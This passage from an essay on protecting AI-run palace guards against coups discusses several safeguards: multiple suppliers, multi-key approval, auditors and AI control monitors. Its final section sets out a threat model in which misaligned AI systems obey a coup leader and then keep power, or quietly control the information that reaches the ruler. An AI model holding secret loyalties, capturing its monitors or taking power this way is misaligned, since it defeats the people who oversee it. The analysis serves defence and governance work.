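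Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's machines would not affect the rest. The essay on secretly loyal AIs similarly argues that models from different companies should check one another's work, since one principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them.

This would work somewhat like the rival guards in Damascus, with some of the same drawbacks. A traitor could turn only part of the force, but there would be more companies where a traitor might work. The loyal machines would also need instructions to fight the disloyal ones and a way to recognise them. If they just kept guarding their own gates, a third of the force might be enough for a coup.

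Different suppliers may not be independent either. They could use the same underlying model, or the same network could carry orders to all their machines. According to the essay, one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, leaving no equal to check its work, and misalignment, unlike a secret loyalty, might appear in every company's systems at once. A poor country may struggle to pay for even one supplier.

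Another safeguard is to require more than one person to approve the use of force. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of joining the plotters or being captured by them. If one person can give the order alone, the plotters have a 10% chance of controlling the guard. If two people must both agree, that chance falls to 1%, but the plotters have a 19% chance of being able to block a legitimate order. If any two of three people can give the order, both chances are 2.8%.

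The calculation assumes that the plotters reach each person separately. In Benin in December 2025, plotters abducted two senior commanders. Keyholders could work in different cities, but they would then know less about what was happening at the palace and might lose contact. A more practical rule might let the machines defend the palace gates without approval but require several keys before they could leave the grounds. That would limit their use against opponents across the city without delaying the response to an attack on the palace.

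### Outside auditors

Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that outside auditors should inspect the training data as well as the finished system. Even that might not be enough, because the research agenda warns that training material can look innocent and still pass on unwanted behaviour. The agenda also recommends that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier of the system being tested.

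Audits also have to continue after delivery, because an update could undo everything the auditors had approved. Separate software could monitor the machines in operation and block suspicious actions, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call AI control. In a guard, this software would need the power to stop the machines from firing. Plotters would then want to take control of the software, and so might the ruler if it blocked his orders.

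A ruler has reason to keep auditors away, because they would learn where his guard was weak and might sell the information. Auditors who depended on him might discover that the machines were secretly loyal to a general, but they would be unlikely to object to the ruler's own control over the guard. Citizens would need auditors who answered to a court or a legislature and could delay the guard's deployment.

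### What a ruler would accept

Torges expects commanders to welcome safeguards that protect their own control and resist those that limit it. On this reasoning, a ruler would want codes to keep out impostors and limits on how much of the force one intruder could reach. He would be less willing to give other people keys or accept a guard that could refuse his orders. His reluctance is a problem because the commander usually has to agree to such restrictions.

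How much a leader would lose by accepting a guard that can refuse his orders depends on why he wants it. A president who expects to leave office on time loses little if the guard won't help him stay, and he gains some assurance that his successor can't use it against him. He also gains some protection if plotters steal his codes, because the guard may reject their orders too. A dictator who wants the guard to arrest judges or fire on protesters would lose more, because it might refuse when he most wanted its help.

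Public pressure is most likely to work where the machines' loyalty is publicly known. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) notes that governance, markets and public scrutiny could restrain overt loyalties, such as ones written into a model's published rules of behaviour. In an autocracy, however, everyone might know that the guard obeyed one man and still be unable to change that.

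Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power. It hopes there would be some he could not remove, such as restrictions that a supplier enforces through the software. Such restrictions would give a foreign company a partial veto over the head of state's guard, and many democratic governments would object to that as strongly as a dictator would.

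### Machines that keep the power

Forethought suggests that if people use misaligned AI systems to carry out a coup, the coup might succeed at first and the systems might then take power themselves. The person who ordered it would be like a ruler whose guard had turned on him, and if he had already replaced his soldiers with AI, he would have no other force to call on. He would probably avoid obviously misaligned systems, so the danger would come from systems that obeyed him until they no longer needed him.

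Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI systems will overthrow governments by military force and thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people suggest. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which an AI must first acquire an army, but it is weaker here because the coup leader would already have given the machines weapons and a place in the palace.

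A better reply, at least for now, is that the machines need people to maintain them, so they could not hold a capital for long against everyone in it. This protection would shrink if robots could maintain one another. An AI system might also leave the ruler in office and control what information reached him, much as some observers think Iran's generals have governed in their leader's name. If the same system prepared his reports and handled his messages, he might not realise he had lost control.

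Steckler argues that poorly controlled military AI is dangerous even without a takeover, and that many of the remedies would help with both problems. The Eurasia Review article proposes one such remedy for defence systems, which is to require that people can stop unauthorised actions in time, confirm from independent records that the actions have stopped, and carry on essential work without the AI. A ruler who had dismissed his human guards would have trouble meeting the last condition, because switching off the machines would leave the palace undefended.
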